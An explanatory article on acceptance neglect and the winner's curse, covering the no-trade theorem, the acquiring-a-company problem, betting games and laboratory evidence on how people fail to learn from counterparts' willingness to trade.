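# Failing to condition on a counterpart's willingness to trade: experiments with people and with language models

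## What does a counterpart's willingness to trade reveal, and what is the mistake?

Acceptance neglect is the mistake of judging a deal without considering what the other side's agreement reveals. People who trade, bet or bid against one another usually know different things, and what they know affects which deals they accept, so their acceptance is evidence of that knowledge. Economists and psychologists have studied this mistake in laboratory experiments since the 1980s, and researchers now test language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, on versions of the same problems.

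Suppose an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and its price is 50. One trader may buy it and another may sell it. Each has a private signal of the asset's value that is right 70% of the time. Given the true value, the two signals are independent. If the buyer's signal is good, meaning it points to 100, her estimate is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, so buying at 50 seems to bring an expected gain of 20.

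But she can buy only if the seller agrees to sell. A seller with a good signal also values the asset at 70 and won't sell it for 50, while one with a bad signal values it at 30 and will. So if the seller agrees, the buyer can infer that his signal was bad. Her good signal and his bad one are equally accurate, so the pair occurs with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 whether the asset is worth 100 or 0, and the two signals cancel out. Her estimate returns to 50, and her expected gain is zero, not 20.

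Her first estimate had no arithmetic error. Of 1,000 buyers with good signals, 700 are looking at an asset worth 100, so the average value is 70. But 580 of the 1,000 face a seller who also has a good signal and refuses to sell, and those sellers keep 490 of the valuable assets. The other 420 buyers face a seller who agrees, and only 210 of them get an asset worth 100, so their average is 50. Only these 420 matter for the decision, because a buyer whose offer the seller refuses neither gains nor loses.

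### The basic terms

Each trader's signal is private information, meaning something one party knows about the value or state at stake and the other does not. The asset has a common value, meaning its worth depends on facts that matter to both sides and not only on personal taste. It will pay 0 or 100 to whoever holds it.

Conditioning on acceptance means estimating what a deal is worth given that the other side agrees to it, instead of on average. In the example, a buyer who does this estimates 50, while a buyer who commits acceptance neglect estimates 70. Most of the research compares choices with the Bayesian benchmark, which is the choice of someone who draws every correct inference from the other side's behaviour. The Bayesian buyer in the example is indifferent at a price of 50 and refuses to pay more.

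Adverse selection is the tendency of a better-informed party to accept mainly the deals that are bad for the other side. The seller in the example knows no more than the buyer overall, but he does know one thing that she does not, and that is enough: the assets that sellers part with are worth 30 on average, and the ones they keep are worth 70. With a fully informed seller the effect is total. He sells at 50 only when the asset is worth nothing, and the buyer loses her 50 every time. (The takeover problem, in which a buyer bids for a company whose owner knows its value, has a seller of this sort.)

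The winner's curse is the loss suffered by a buyer or bidder who did not allow for the fact that winning is bad news about the asset's value. If the price in the example rises to 60, a buyer who thinks the asset is worth 70 still wants it, a seller with a bad signal is willing to sell, and the buyer loses 10 on average. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes this loss from a milder version in which the winner gets less than she expected. The buyer who pays 50 and expects to gain 20 suffers only the milder version.

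The term comes from auctions, where a bidder learns from winning, rather than from a seller's consent, that everybody else thought the object was worth less. Thaler describes an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each worth $8, to classes of business students. The students' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid in the 48 auctions was $10.01, because the winner was whoever overestimated the object's value the most.

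A buyer who conditions on the seller's agreement should lower her estimate more when his behaviour follows his information more closely. Suppose the seller always sells on a bad signal but also sells half the time on a good one, out of carelessness or a need for cash. His agreement is then weaker evidence, and the buyer's estimate falls only from 70 to about 64. If he sells regardless of his signal, his agreement reveals nothing and 70 is correct. Conditioning on acceptance therefore differs from a general suspicion of people who want to trade.

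In laboratory experiments, the winner's curse persists despite public information, high stakes and moderate experience, and fades only among extremely experienced bidders, according to the summary by Cohen and Li (2026) in *Cursed Rationalizability*. The best-known measure of the mistake is cursedness, which Eyster and Rabin (2005) introduced in *Cursed Equilibrium*. It is the weight a player gives to the false belief that others' actions are unrelated to what those others know.

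### The no-trade result

The example generalises. Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, considered traders who have made every worthwhile exchange before each receives some private information. They proved that this information cannot give the traders a reason to trade with one another. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that every trader is willing to make it, then every trader is indifferent between making it and doing nothing. If they all strictly dislike risk, the only trade that meets the condition is no trade. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. According to a footnote in the paper, the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about refusing to join any club that would have him as a member.

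The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that in some commonly known circumstances all the traders were willing and at least one of them expected a real gain. Before the news came, they could have signed a contract to make this trade if those circumstances arose, and it would have helped at least one of them without hurting anyone. But they had already made every exchange of that kind. The theorem still allows trade when everyone is exactly indifferent, as the buyer and seller are at a price of 50. If each had to pay a fee of 1, neither should agree.

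The underlying idea comes from Aumann (1976), who showed in *Agreeing to Disagree* that two people who start with the same probabilities cannot end up with different probabilities for an event if those final probabilities are common knowledge between them.

People usually state the no-trade result with three assumptions: a common prior, common knowledge of rationality, and no other gain from trade. Each assumption plays a different role in the result.

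A common prior means that the parties assigned the same probabilities before they received any private information. It ensures that the buyer's expected gain, over the cases in which they trade, equals the seller's expected loss. Without a common prior, both can expect to gain. Suppose the buyer initially gives the asset a 60% chance of being worth 100 and nothing otherwise, while the seller gives it 40%. If they then receive opposite signals that cancel out, their estimates return to 60 and 40, and at a price of 50 each expects to make 10. Milgrom and Stokey require a weaker condition than a common prior. Traders may disagree about how likely the asset is to be valuable, provided that they agree on how likely each signal is if the asset is valuable and if it is not, because they will already have traded on their other disagreements before the signals arrive.

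Conversely, according to a theorem in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (2024), either a common prior exists or there is some trade that all parties would accept. The common prior assumption is therefore central to ruling out trade, but some cases do not need it. Galanis (2025), in *No Trade Under Verifiable Information*, points out that if everybody knows that one trader always knows the asset's true value, nobody else should deal with that trader, whatever their priors.

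The 70% example requires little common knowledge of rationality, because the buyer only has to notice that a seller with a good signal would refuse. Milgrom and Stokey give a bet that requires more steps of inference. Trader 1 wins a dollar from trader 2 if the outcome is A, and pays trader 2 a dollar if it is B. One of five clues turns up, and each trader learns only that the clue belongs to a certain group.

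| Clue | Probability with outcome A | Probability with outcome B | What trader 1 learns | What trader 2 learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the clue is 3. Trader 1 learns "3 or 4" and gives A a probability of 2/3. Trader 2 learns "2 or 3" and gives B a probability of 2/3. If both look only at their own information, both take the bet.

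Now suppose trader 1 considers what trader 2's acceptance reveals, but assumes that she looks only at her own information. She has learned either "2 or 3" or "4 or 5", and B is more likely in both cases (2/3 and 5/9), so she would accept either way. Her acceptance therefore reveals nothing, and trader 1 still bets. He has correctly conditioned on her acceptance, given what he believes about her.

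The bet collapses only if each trader can count on the other to reason through every step. Trader 2 refuses if she learns that the clue is 1, since B then has a probability of only 1/5. So if trader 1 learns "1 or 2" and she accepts, the clue must be 2, where A has a probability of 1/4, and he should refuse. By the same argument from the other end, trader 2 should refuse if she learns "4 or 5". She therefore accepts only if she learns "2 or 3", and a trader 1 who has learned "3 or 4" can conclude that the clue is 3. The odds there are even, so the bet is worth nothing and anyone even slightly risk-averse declines. Economists call this kind of argument unravelling. Taking a bet like this one does not prove acceptance neglect, since a careful person who has a low opinion of the other side's reasoning might take it too.

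The assumption that there is no other gain from trade rules out ordinary reasons to trade, such as the seller needing cash, the buyer wanting insurance, or one of them liking the object more. Where such reasons exist, the counterpart's agreement can be good news. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (2026) models a buyer and seller with opposed tastes, so that facts that raise the asset's value to one lower it to the other. The seller agrees when his signal suggests that the asset does not suit him, which is when it is likely to suit the buyer. Each finds the trade more attractive on learning that the other is willing, and they trade in 4/9 of cases. A buyer in this market who ignored the seller's agreement would be too reluctant to buy, which is the same error as in the 70% example but with the opposite effect.

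### Other reasons why people trade

Some of the enormous volume of trade in financial markets may well come from acceptance neglect, but trade alone is weak evidence of it. Real gains from trade, different priors and enjoyment of risk can each lead two people to trade without any failure of inference, and an outside observer of a stock market can rarely tell which of them is at work. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues (2008) remark in *No-Trade in the Laboratory* that the answer depends on preferences and beliefs that nobody can observe in the field. A laboratory can control those preferences and beliefs.

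Real gains from trade are the easiest to remove. The experimenter makes the asset pay the same to everyone, so whatever one side wins the other loses. In some of their markets, Angrisani and colleagues added a fixed commission for each party to a trade, which made trade worthwhile for both. Early on, people traded about as much without the commission as with it. Over 30 rounds, trade held steady in the markets with a commission and fell substantially in those without one. The similar start is what one would expect if people do not work out the no-trade argument in their heads, and the later fall suggests that people learned some of it from their losses.

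Different priors are subtler, because they include overconfidence. In the 70% example, a buyer might believe that her own signal is right 80% of the time and the seller's 70%. When he agrees to sell, she correctly infers that his signal is bad, but she still values the asset at about 63 and buys at 50. Her mistake is overrating her own signal, since she has already taken his willingness to sell into account. An experimenter can make this less likely by announcing the odds and having a computer draw the signals, though subjects may not believe what they are told.

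Someone who enjoys risk might buy at 50 even knowing that the asset is worth 50. People who come to a laboratory to trade may also trade because they are bored. To account for this, Angrisani and colleagues ran control sessions in which they made one or both traders' information public. They used the amount of trade that remained when neither trader had private information as their baseline, rather than zero.

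The clearest way to separate acceptance neglect from rival explanations is to show people the signal they would otherwise have to infer. A buyer who enjoys risk or trusts her own signal too much should carry on as before, while a buyer who had failed to think about the seller's signal should change her mind. *On The Cognitive Foundations of Trade* (Magnani and Oprea, 2026) uses this idea in an experiment with 250 online participants, who play a game similar to the 70% example. Two people hold different assets, one worth $10 and the other $2, and each receives a signal that is effectively 70% accurate. They can swap if both agree, for a fee of $2 each. Someone whose signal is unfavourable to her own asset seems to gain $1.20 on average by swapping, after the fee. But if her partner also swaps only on an unfavourable signal, the two signals cancel and she loses $2 on average.

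Among participants with an unfavourable signal, 66% agreed to swap when they had to infer their partner's signal, and 32% did when they could see that it pointed the other way. Attitudes to risk cannot explain either figure, because a swap exchanges one risky asset for another that is just as risky. Part of the 32% is noise, since between 10% and 20% of participants swapped even when their own signal favoured keeping their asset. Another part comes from people who gave their own signal more weight than their partner's equally good one. Magnani and Oprea attribute acceptance neglect, the failure to reason about the partner's willingness to trade, to between 33% and 54% of participants. They also tested overconfidence by making the accuracy of a signal depend on its owner's score in a reasoning test. Trade increased, but it was unrelated to how highly people rated themselves against their partners.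 Acceptance neglect is therefore the largest single part of the 66% on these numbers, but it would be a mistake to attribute the whole figure to it.

### The question to ask

A trader who conditions on acceptance has to estimate what the trade would be worth if the counterpart accepted, before she knows whether they will. Her estimate can change with the price, because the price affects who accepts.

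A buyer with a good signal faces sellers who look only at their own signals. At a price of 75 every seller accepts, so she learns nothing about a seller's signal from his acceptance. The asset is worth 70 to her, and she should refuse. At 60 only sellers with bad signals accept. Acceptance lowers the asset's value to her to 50, so she should refuse again. At 40 the same sellers still accept, because they think the asset is worth 30. It is still worth 50 to her, so she should buy, and she makes 10 on average. The seller loses that 10 because he did not consider that only a buyer with a good signal would pay 40.

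## How do people bid in the acquiring-a-company problem, and do they learn?

In the acquiring-a-company problem, or takeover problem, the buyer names the price herself, unlike in the last example, and her offer determines which sellers accept. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, used the problem to study bargaining between people with different information, and other researchers have since tried many ways to help people solve it.

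### The problem and its answer

Company A is thinking of buying Company T. Under its current managers, T is worth between $0 and $100 a share, depending on the outcome of an oil exploration project, and every value in that range is equally likely. Whatever that value is, T is worth 50% more to A. A must make a single offer before the drilling results come in. T's managers see the results before they answer, and they accept any offer that is at least as high as the company's value to them. How much should A offer per share?

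Call the company's value to the seller v and the bid b. The seller accepts when v is at most b, which happens with probability b/100. Every value between 0 and b is equally likely among the companies whose owners accept, so those companies are worth b/2 on average to their owners and 1.5 × b/2 = 0.75b to the buyer. She pays b, so she loses 0.25b on the average purchase. Her expected profit from making the bid is

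(b/100) × (−0.25b) = −0.0025b²

which is negative for every bid above zero. The best bid is therefore zero, which amounts to making no offer. Bids above 100 are no better, because every seller accepts them and the average company is worth only 75 to the buyer.

Sellers accept a bid of 60 in 60% of cases. The companies they sell are worth 30 on average under current management and 45 to the buyer, so she loses an average of 15 when a seller accepts. Including the 40% of cases with no sale, she loses 9 on average.

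The no-trade result does not apply here, because both sides know that the company is worth more to the buyer. If it is worth 40 to the seller, it is worth 60 to the buyer, and any price in between would benefit both. But the buyer doesn't know the company's value, and if a bid is high enough for the owner of a good company to accept, the owner of any worse company would accept it too. She can expect to make money only if the company is worth more than twice as much to her as to the seller, and here it is worth only 50% more.

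Samuelson and Bazerman also used two versions of the problem in which the buyer can make a profit. The last column of the table gives the range of bids that would be profitable for both sides if the seller, like the buyer, knew only the average value of the company.

| Value to the seller | Value to the buyer | Best bid | Expected profit from the best bid | Bids that look profitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
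| 30 or 60, equally likely | 30 or 130 | 60 | 20 | 45 to 80 |
| 0 to 100, all equally likely | 30 more than to the seller | 30 | 4.50 | 50 to 80 |
| 0 to 100, all equally likely | 50% more than to the seller | 0 | 0 | 50 to 75 |

In the version with only two possible values, acceptance neglect can make a buyer bid too little. She may offer 50 because the company is worth 45 to its seller on average, but only a seller whose company is worth 30 accepts, and she loses 20. If she offers 60, every seller accepts, and she makes 20 because the companies are worth 80 to her on average.

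### What people bid

The version with a best bid of zero became the standard one. Thaler reports that Samuelson and Bazerman gave it to 123 people with no money at stake and 66 with a financial incentive. In both groups more than 90% made a positive bid, and most bid between 50 and 75. Those with money at stake bid slightly less. Min Jae-hyung (2014), in a Korean book on managerial judgement, reports a similar pattern among 240 business students at Sogang University in Seoul, who had five minutes to think about the problem in 2009. Only 28 gave the right answer of zero, while 119 bid between 50 and 75.

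According to Thaler, the typical subject reasons that the company is worth 50 on average to the seller and 75 to the buyer, so any price in between should leave both with a profit. If this buyer bids 60, she expects to gain 15 if the seller accepts. She actually loses 15 on average, because the companies she can get for 60 are worth an average of 45 to her.

Samuelson and Bazerman argue that people simplify the problem by acting as though the seller had the same information as they do, even when the instructions say otherwise. If the seller knew only the average, he would accept any bid above 50, and the company would be worth 75 to the buyer on average, so a bid slightly above 50 would be best.

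The size of the bids is some evidence for this explanation. Suppose a buyer understood that the seller knows the company's value, and therefore that higher bids succeed more often, but still thought the company was worth 75 whenever she got it. She would maximise (b/100) × (75 − b) by bidding 37.5. Most people bid well above that, which suggests that many of them did not think about the seller's decision at all, rather than thinking about it but failing to see that an accepted bid implies a lower value.

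The mistake hurts the buyer on average but increases the two sides' combined gain. When a buyer bids 60, on average the seller gains 18 and the buyer loses 9, so together they are 9 better off than if the buyer had made no offer. Samuelson and Bazerman point out that their subjects reached more agreements than perfectly rational bargainers would have.

### What informed sellers do

A seller could exploit buyers who think like this. If a buyer believes that the company is worth 75 to her whatever the seller does, the owner of a worthless company can ask for 70 and get it. Samuelson and Bazerman also ran sessions in which the seller named the price and the buyer could only accept or refuse, but the sellers did not take full advantage of what they knew. Samuelson and Bazerman concluded that both sides underestimate how much it matters that one of them is better informed.

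Later experiments suggest that honesty, as well as poor reasoning, keeps some sellers from taking full advantage of buyers. In *Experience and Gender Effects in an Acquiring-a-Company Experiment Allowing for Value Messages* (Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues, 2015), 376 students in Jena played 30 rounds as either buyers or sellers, with a new partner each round. Before each offer, the seller sent the buyer a message about the company's value, which could be false. In theory such messages are uninformative, because the owner of a bad company benefits from claiming that it is a good one. Sellers overstated the value 71% of the time, but they told the truth 16% of the time and understated it 12% of the time. They were less considerate when deciding whether to sell, accepting almost 99% of offers that at least matched the company's value to them.

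In *Transparent Dealing instead of Insider Haggling*, Di Cagno, Ferrari and colleagues (2023) let the seller set the price and choose how to deal with the same buyer over six periods. He could keep the company's value private and, in each period, name a price and make an unverifiable claim about the value. Or he could commit in advance to taking a fixed share of the gains from trade, which would let the buyer work out the value from the price. If the buyer draws correct inferences, the seller earns at least as much on average by committing as by keeping the value private. He earns more when the company is worth over half as much to him as to her, because she should then refuse every price if he keeps the value private.

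Most sellers chose transparency, but secretive sellers earned more on average. One possible reason is that buyers again showed acceptance neglect, accepting prices from secretive sellers that they should have refused. Another is that transparent sellers asked for less than they could have got.

### Practice, feedback and changing roles

Thaler describes an experiment in which most people showed no sign of learning to avoid this mistake, although economists often predict that people will stop making such mistakes after losing money on them a few times. Sheryl Weiner, Max Bazerman and John Carroll had 69 MBA students at Northwestern University play the takeover problem 20 times on a computer for money. After each round the students learned the company's true value, whether the seller had accepted, and how much they had made or lost. Five students learned to bid a dollar or less, in round 8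 on average. The other 64 showed no sign of learning, and the average bid rose in the last few rounds.

In *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) gave subjects repeated feedback and experience in both roles, but neither eliminated the winner's curse. Playing the seller ought to help more than repetition, because a seller sees directly that she accepts a bid of 60 for a company worth 10 and refuses it for one worth 90. Tan (2025), in *The Winner's Curse in a Takeover Game with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information*, studies a takeover game in which the buyer also has private information. Tan's model allows for cursedness and predicts that the information players reveal, and the efficiency of the outcome, depend on the size of the stakes and on how unequal the two sides' information is. One experiment varies that inequality, and the other tests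 whether experience in different roles changes people's cursedness.

Grosskopf, Bereby-Meyer and Bazerman (2007), in *On the robustness of the winner's curse phenomenon*, tried to make the problem easier to understand. They gave people versions of it with different numbers, asked them to compare the versions, and showed them the full history of their own bids and results. They also replaced the computer that usually plays the seller with a person, in case people find it easier to imagine what a person knows. They were surprised that none of these changes improved people's understanding.

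Casari, Zhang and Jackson (2015), in *Same Process, Different Outcomes*, reviewed nine earlier experiments with the problem and also found that people kept overbidding even when researchers paid them for good results, gave them hints or put their intellectual reputations at stake. Unusually analytical people also overbid.

Experience does have some effect. In the experiment with sellers' messages, Di Cagno and colleagues found that 31% of offers in the first ten rounds were at least as high as the company's value to the buyer, so the buyer could not profit if the seller accepted. That share was still 23% in the last ten rounds, after 20 rounds of practice. Buyers also became more suspicious, and the share of offers so low that a truthful seller would have had to refuse them rose from about 50% to 65%. These buyers may also have learned that sellers lie, which is easier than learning to condition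 on acceptance.

### Why feedback teaches so slowly

Part of the explanation is that overbidding is often profitable. A buyer who bids b makes a profit when the seller accepts and the company is worth more than b to her, which happens when v is between two-thirds of b and b. So a third of purchases make money at any bid up to 100. The possible results of a bid of 60 are as follows.

| Company's value to the seller | Share of rounds | What happens | Buyer's average result |
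|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | 40% | The seller accepts | Loses 30 |
| 40 to 60 | 20% | The seller accepts | Gains 15 |
| 60 to 100 | 40% | The seller refuses | 0 |

A buyer who bids 60 therefore avoids losing money in most rounds. The rounds in which the seller refuses can be the most misleading. If the buyer then learns the company's true value, she finds that it would have been worth between 90 and 150 to her, so she seems to have missed a bargain by bidding too little. A natural response is to bid more next time. This may be one reason the average bid of Weiner's students drifted upwards, though the experiment cannot confirm it.

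Bidders also have trouble telling from their results whether one bid is better than another. A bid of 60 loses 9 a round on average and a bid of 50 loses 6.25, a difference of 2.75, but the result of a single round at 60 has a standard deviation of about 21. A bidder who compared only her average results would need to make each bid nearly 400 times before the difference was twice its standard error. No experiment of this kind lasts nearly that long.

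Bereby-Meyer and Grosskopf (2008), in *Overcoming the winner's curse*, argue that the mistake persists because the feedback is ambiguous and because people learn adaptively, adjusting their behaviour to recent results instead of working out why those results occurred. The result of a bid may not reflect how good the bid was, so an adaptive learner often draws the wrong lesson. People's performance improved significantly when the researchers reduced the variability of the feedback.

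Fudenberg and Peysakhovich (2016) found a compatible result in a similar problem. People who could see a record of their past outcomes did little better than those who could not, but people who received averages of those outcomes came most of the way to the best bid. If that is right, forgetting is not the main difficulty, because the subjects with a record had all the data that went into the averages but failed to combine it.

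But noise can't be the whole explanation. A buyer who bids 60 in each of 20 rounds loses 180 on average, and about 97% of such buyers end up behind, so nearly all of them can see by the end that they are losing money. They don't understand why, though, so a run of losses looks much like bad luck. Better feedback may also lead people to a better bid without teaching them to condition on acceptance. Someone who has learned from averages that low bids do better in this problem might still overbid in the next one, or underbid in the version where the best bid is 60.

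### Do groups do better?

Companies rarely leave a takeover to one person. A group might do as well as its best member, since anyone who understands the problem can explain it to the others in a few sentences. Casari and colleagues tested this by comparing individuals with groups of three.

They changed the problem so that the best bid was above zero, because some people may bid out of boredom when the right answer is to do nothing for 20 rounds. As in the original, the company was worth 50% more to the buyer than to the seller, and a computer played the seller. In the easy version the company could have only five values (38, 60, 90, 130 or 240), and the best bid of 60 earned an average of 5.4. In the hard version it could have any whole-number value from 21 to 120. The best bid was 42, and any bid above 63 lost money on average.

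Everyone bid alone for the first six rounds. Over the next 20, some people continued alone and others worked in fixed groups of three. Each group member proposed a bid, the three exchanged messages for two minutes, and they then had to agree unanimously on a bid or earn nothing for that round. In the table below, good bids are at or close to the best one, and losing bids have a negative expected profit.

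| Version and treatment | Good bids, first six rounds (all alone) | Good bids, last eight rounds | Losing bids, first six rounds (all alone) | Losing bids, last eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 30 individuals | 35.6% | 35.4% | 20.0% | 19.2% |
| Easy, 20 groups | 30.6% | 51.9% | 18.3% | 10.6% |
| Hard, 15 individuals | 15.6% | 22.5% | 70.0% | 68.3% |
| Hard, 10 groups | 22.2% | 17.5% | 64.4% | 48.8% |

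The individuals hardly improved in either version, so boredom probably doesn't explain why people fail to learn in the original problem. A subject who is almost bankrupt can rationally make a reckless bid, since the experimenter will absorb most of the loss, but Casari and colleagues found that this could account for only 1.5% of the bids in the easy version and none in the hard one.

In the easy version, people bid better as soon as they began working in groups. In the hard version, bidding at first got worse after the switch to groups. Only 6.7% of bids in the first six group rounds were good, and 75% were losing bids. Unlike individuals, the groups then improved with practice, but by the end they made good bids no more often than their members had when bidding alone. Only ten groups played the hard version, so the exact figures are not very reliable.

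Casari and colleagues trace both results to how the groups settled disagreements. If one member's understanding were enough to persuade the other two, about 66% of groups in the easy version and 53% in the hard version should have made good bids, judging by how often people made them on their own. The actual figures were about 51% and 13%. When members disagreed, the group tended to adopt the middle proposal rather than the best one. For example, if the three proposals in the hard version are 42, 65 and 75, the group bids 65 and loses money on average, although one member had the right answer. Adopting the middle proposal protects a group from its worst member when most people are roughly right, but it overrules the best member when most people are wrong.

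This happened even though the member with the right answer had two minutes in every round to argue for it. The argument may be harder to convey than it seems, or people who bid well may not always have been able to explain why their bids were right. People may also have proposed bids they thought the others would accept, since proposals had no direct effect on earnings.

### Experienced bidders

Thaler describes an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin, published in 1989, that tested whether people who bid for a living do better than students. Managers from construction firms took part in auctions where the lowest bid wins, as when firms compete for a building contract. The winner's curse takes a slightly different form in these auctions, because the winner is likely to be the bidder who most underestimated the cost. The managers did no better and no worse than students, though the researchers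 had worried about losing a lot of money to them.

This is surprising, since a construction firm that regularly fell for the winner's curse would soon go out of business. Dyer, Kagel and Levin think the managers had learned rules of thumb that protect them in their own trade, but not the principle behind those rules. The rules depend on familiar cues that the laboratory did not provide, so they did not help the managers there.

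An experiment by Kagel and Levin, which Thaler also reports, fits this account. Each bidder received an estimate of an object's value and submitted a sealed bid, typically first in a group of three to five and later in a group of six or seven. In the small groups, people made 65% of the profit that rational, risk-neutral bidders would have made. In the large groups, they lost $0.88 per auction, while rational bidders would have gained $4.68. Winning against more rivals is stronger evidence that the bidder's estimate was too high, so bidders should become more cautious as the group grows. People instead bid more aggressively, so their experience in small groups had not taught them what winning implies about the object's value.

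Better results among experienced subjects may partly reflect who comes back for a second session. Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects*, found that bidders who went bankrupt or earned little in common-value auctions were less likely to return. Returning bidders can therefore do better than beginners even if nobody has learned anything, and estimates of learning that ignore this are misleading. The study also found that people with lower college entrance test scores were more prone to the winner's curse, as were economics and business students.

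Arroyabe and Hussinger (2023), in *Acquisition Experience and the Winner's Curse in Corporate Acquisitions*, conclude that what firms learn from making real acquisitions does not prevent them from overpaying for the next one. But acceptance neglect need not be the reason. The economist Richard Roll, whose proposal Thaler discusses, suggested that managers overpay for other companies because they are too confident in their own valuations.

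## Do people accept bets that cannot benefit both sides?

In a bet for money, whatever one side wins the other loses, so the players lack the reason to trade that even an overpaying buyer has when a company is worth more to her than to its owner. Economists have studied whether people accept such bets anyway in betting games, where the stakes are fixed and each player can only accept or refuse, and in trading games, where the players also choose the price.

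### The betting game

The betting game is similar to the five-clue bet described earlier, but simpler. According to Cohen and Li, Doron Sonsino, Ido Erev and Sharon Gilat introduced it in an unpublished 2002 working paper. The payoffs below come from a later experiment, reported in Søvik's *Strength of dominance and depths of reasoning* (2009) and reanalysed by Cohen and Li.

One of four equally likely states is true, and each player learns only which group of states contains it. The players then decide simultaneously whether to bet. The bet takes effect only if both accept. Otherwise, each receives 1.

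| State | What player 1 learns | What player 2 learns | Player 1's result if both bet | Player 2's result if both bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A or B | A | +32 | −32 |
| B | A or B | B or C | −28 | +28 |
| C | C or D | B or C | +20 | −20 |
| D | C or D | D | −16 | +16 |

Economists use "type" for each piece of information a player might have, so player 1 has two types here and player 2 has three. Going only by their own information, players of almost every type expect more from betting than the 1 they would get by refusing. A player 1 who learns "A or B" expects to win 2 on average, and so does one who learns "C or D". A player 2 who learns "B or C" expects 4, and one who learns "D" is sure of 16. Only a player 2 who learns "A" has an obvious reason to refuse.

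That one refusal is enough to rule out a bet in every state. If player 2 refuses in state A, a player 1 who has learned "A or B" can bet only in state B, where she loses 28, so she should refuse too. Then a player 2 who has learned "B or C" will find a partner only in state C, where he loses 20, so he should refuse. A player 1 who has learned "C or D" will then find a partner only in state D, where she loses 16, so she should also refuse. Player 2 would still like to bet in state D, but he would have no partner.

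Each step relies on the one before it, so some types need more reasoning than others. The "A or B" type only has to notice that nobody accepts a certain loss. The "C or D" type has to trust player 2 to realize that the "A or B" type will refuse the bet, because that type expects player 2 to refuse it in state A.

The types also differ in what the mistake costs them. Suppose everyone looks only at their own information, so the bet goes ahead in states B, C and D. Player 1 then averages −5.75 over the four states and player 2 averages 6.25. All of player 1's losses come from the "A or B" type, who expected 2 but averages −13.5, because the bet never goes ahead in A, where she would win 32, and always does in B, where she loses 28. The other types get what they expected. Their counterparts accept in every state these types consider possible, so they learn nothing from acceptance.

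### How often people bet

According to the summary by Angrisani and colleagues, people bet frequently in the original experiment, and the betting declined only slowly as they repeated the game. Søvik's replication made several changes, including higher stakes and the strategy method, in which people decide in advance what they would do for each piece of information they might receive. Angrisani and colleagues report that her subjects bet much less often and made fewer choices that would be wrong whatever the other player did. Their behaviour was consistent with two to four steps of reasoning.

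It isn't clear which change mattered. Higher stakes may have made people think harder. The strategy method may have helped because someone who fills in a decision for state A, and sees that she would refuse, is more likely to remember this when she fills in the decision for the other role or imagines the other player doing the same.

Even so, a substantial share of the "A or B", "B or C" and "C or D" types bet. Cohen and Li's analysis of Søvik's figures implies that the "D" type bet most often, as expected, and that the "A or B" type bet less often than the other two types that should have refused. The "A or B" type's betting rate halved in later rounds.

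Experience is most instructive for the "A or B" type, because she almost never wins. She loses 28 on every bet that goes ahead, unless player 2 mistakenly accepts a certain loss in state A. In the takeover problem, a buyer who overbids still makes money on a third of her purchases, which hides her mistake. The "C or D" type also has a much harder time learning the lesson, because she wins 20 whenever the state is C and the other player accepts.

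### Which bets are mistakes?

Whether the other two types should bet depends on how often the players they face accept. If player 1 accepts, betting leaves a "B or C" player 27 better off than refusing in state B and 21 worse off in state C. So he gains on average from betting if "A or B" players accept more than 7/9 as often as "C or D" players. Similarly, a "C or D" player gains if "B or C" players accept more than 17/19 as often as "D" players.

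A "B or C" player who bets may therefore have reasoned correctly about a population in which many people bet carelessly. This defence weakens over time, because once "A or B" players have halved their betting, the bet can be profitable for him only if "C or D" players have reduced theirs by more than a third.

*Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, 2009) explores models that allow for this sort of belief. Players in these models choose better options more often than worse ones, but some respond to payoffs more reliably than others. In one version, every player underestimates how reliably the others respond. Such a player could understand the unravelling argument and still bet.

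The "A or B" type therefore gives the cleanest evidence of acceptance neglect in the game. She can justify betting only by assuming that player 2 will knowingly accept a loss of 32 almost as often as he accepts when he doesn't know the state.

Søvik also ran a second version in which a player who offers to bet and is refused gets 0 instead of 1. In the first version, a player who is sure the other will refuse gets 1 whether or not she accepts, so some of the betting could have come from people who had solved the game and saw no harm in accepting. In the second version, such a player should refuse. The steps of reasoning are otherwise nearly the same.

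Betting was lower in the second version over its 24 rounds, by 20 to 27 percentage points for the three types who should refuse. But this does not show that the extra refusals came from people who had reasoned through the game. Suppose an "A or B" player thinks that acceptance reveals nothing, but knows that other people sometimes refuse. In the first version she should always bet, because she gets 2 instead of 1 if the bet goes ahead and still gets 1 if it doesn't. In the second, her expected payoff from betting is 2 times the chance of acceptance, which beats the certain 1 only if that chance is above one half. She may therefore refuse while still ignoring what acceptance reveals.

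### Risk, enjoyment and confusion in betting games

Attitudes to risk would mostly have discouraged Søvik's subjects from betting. Someone who minds losing a sum twice as much as she enjoys winning it would value the "A or B" bet at (32 − 2 × 28)/2 = −12, and the other two bets that she ought to refuse at −6. Psychologists often use this loss aversion to explain why people turn down gambles that are favourable on average. If Søvik's subjects were loss averse, the betting rates would understate how many of them failed to see what a counterpart's acceptance reveals. Subjects who like risk would raise the rates.

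Enjoyment and confusion are harder to rule out. *On loss aversion, level-1 reasoning, and betting*, a 2015 paper by Erev, Gilat-Yihyie and colleagues, tests them indirectly with negative-sum betting games, in which the two players' combined result is below zero. Suppose that in the game above the organiser took 4 from each player whenever a bet went ahead. The "A or B" and "C or D" types would now expect −2 from betting and the "B or C" type would expect 0, so even a player who looked only at her own information would have no reason to bet. Erev and colleagues found high rates of betting in games where both loss aversion and this shallow reasoning imply none.

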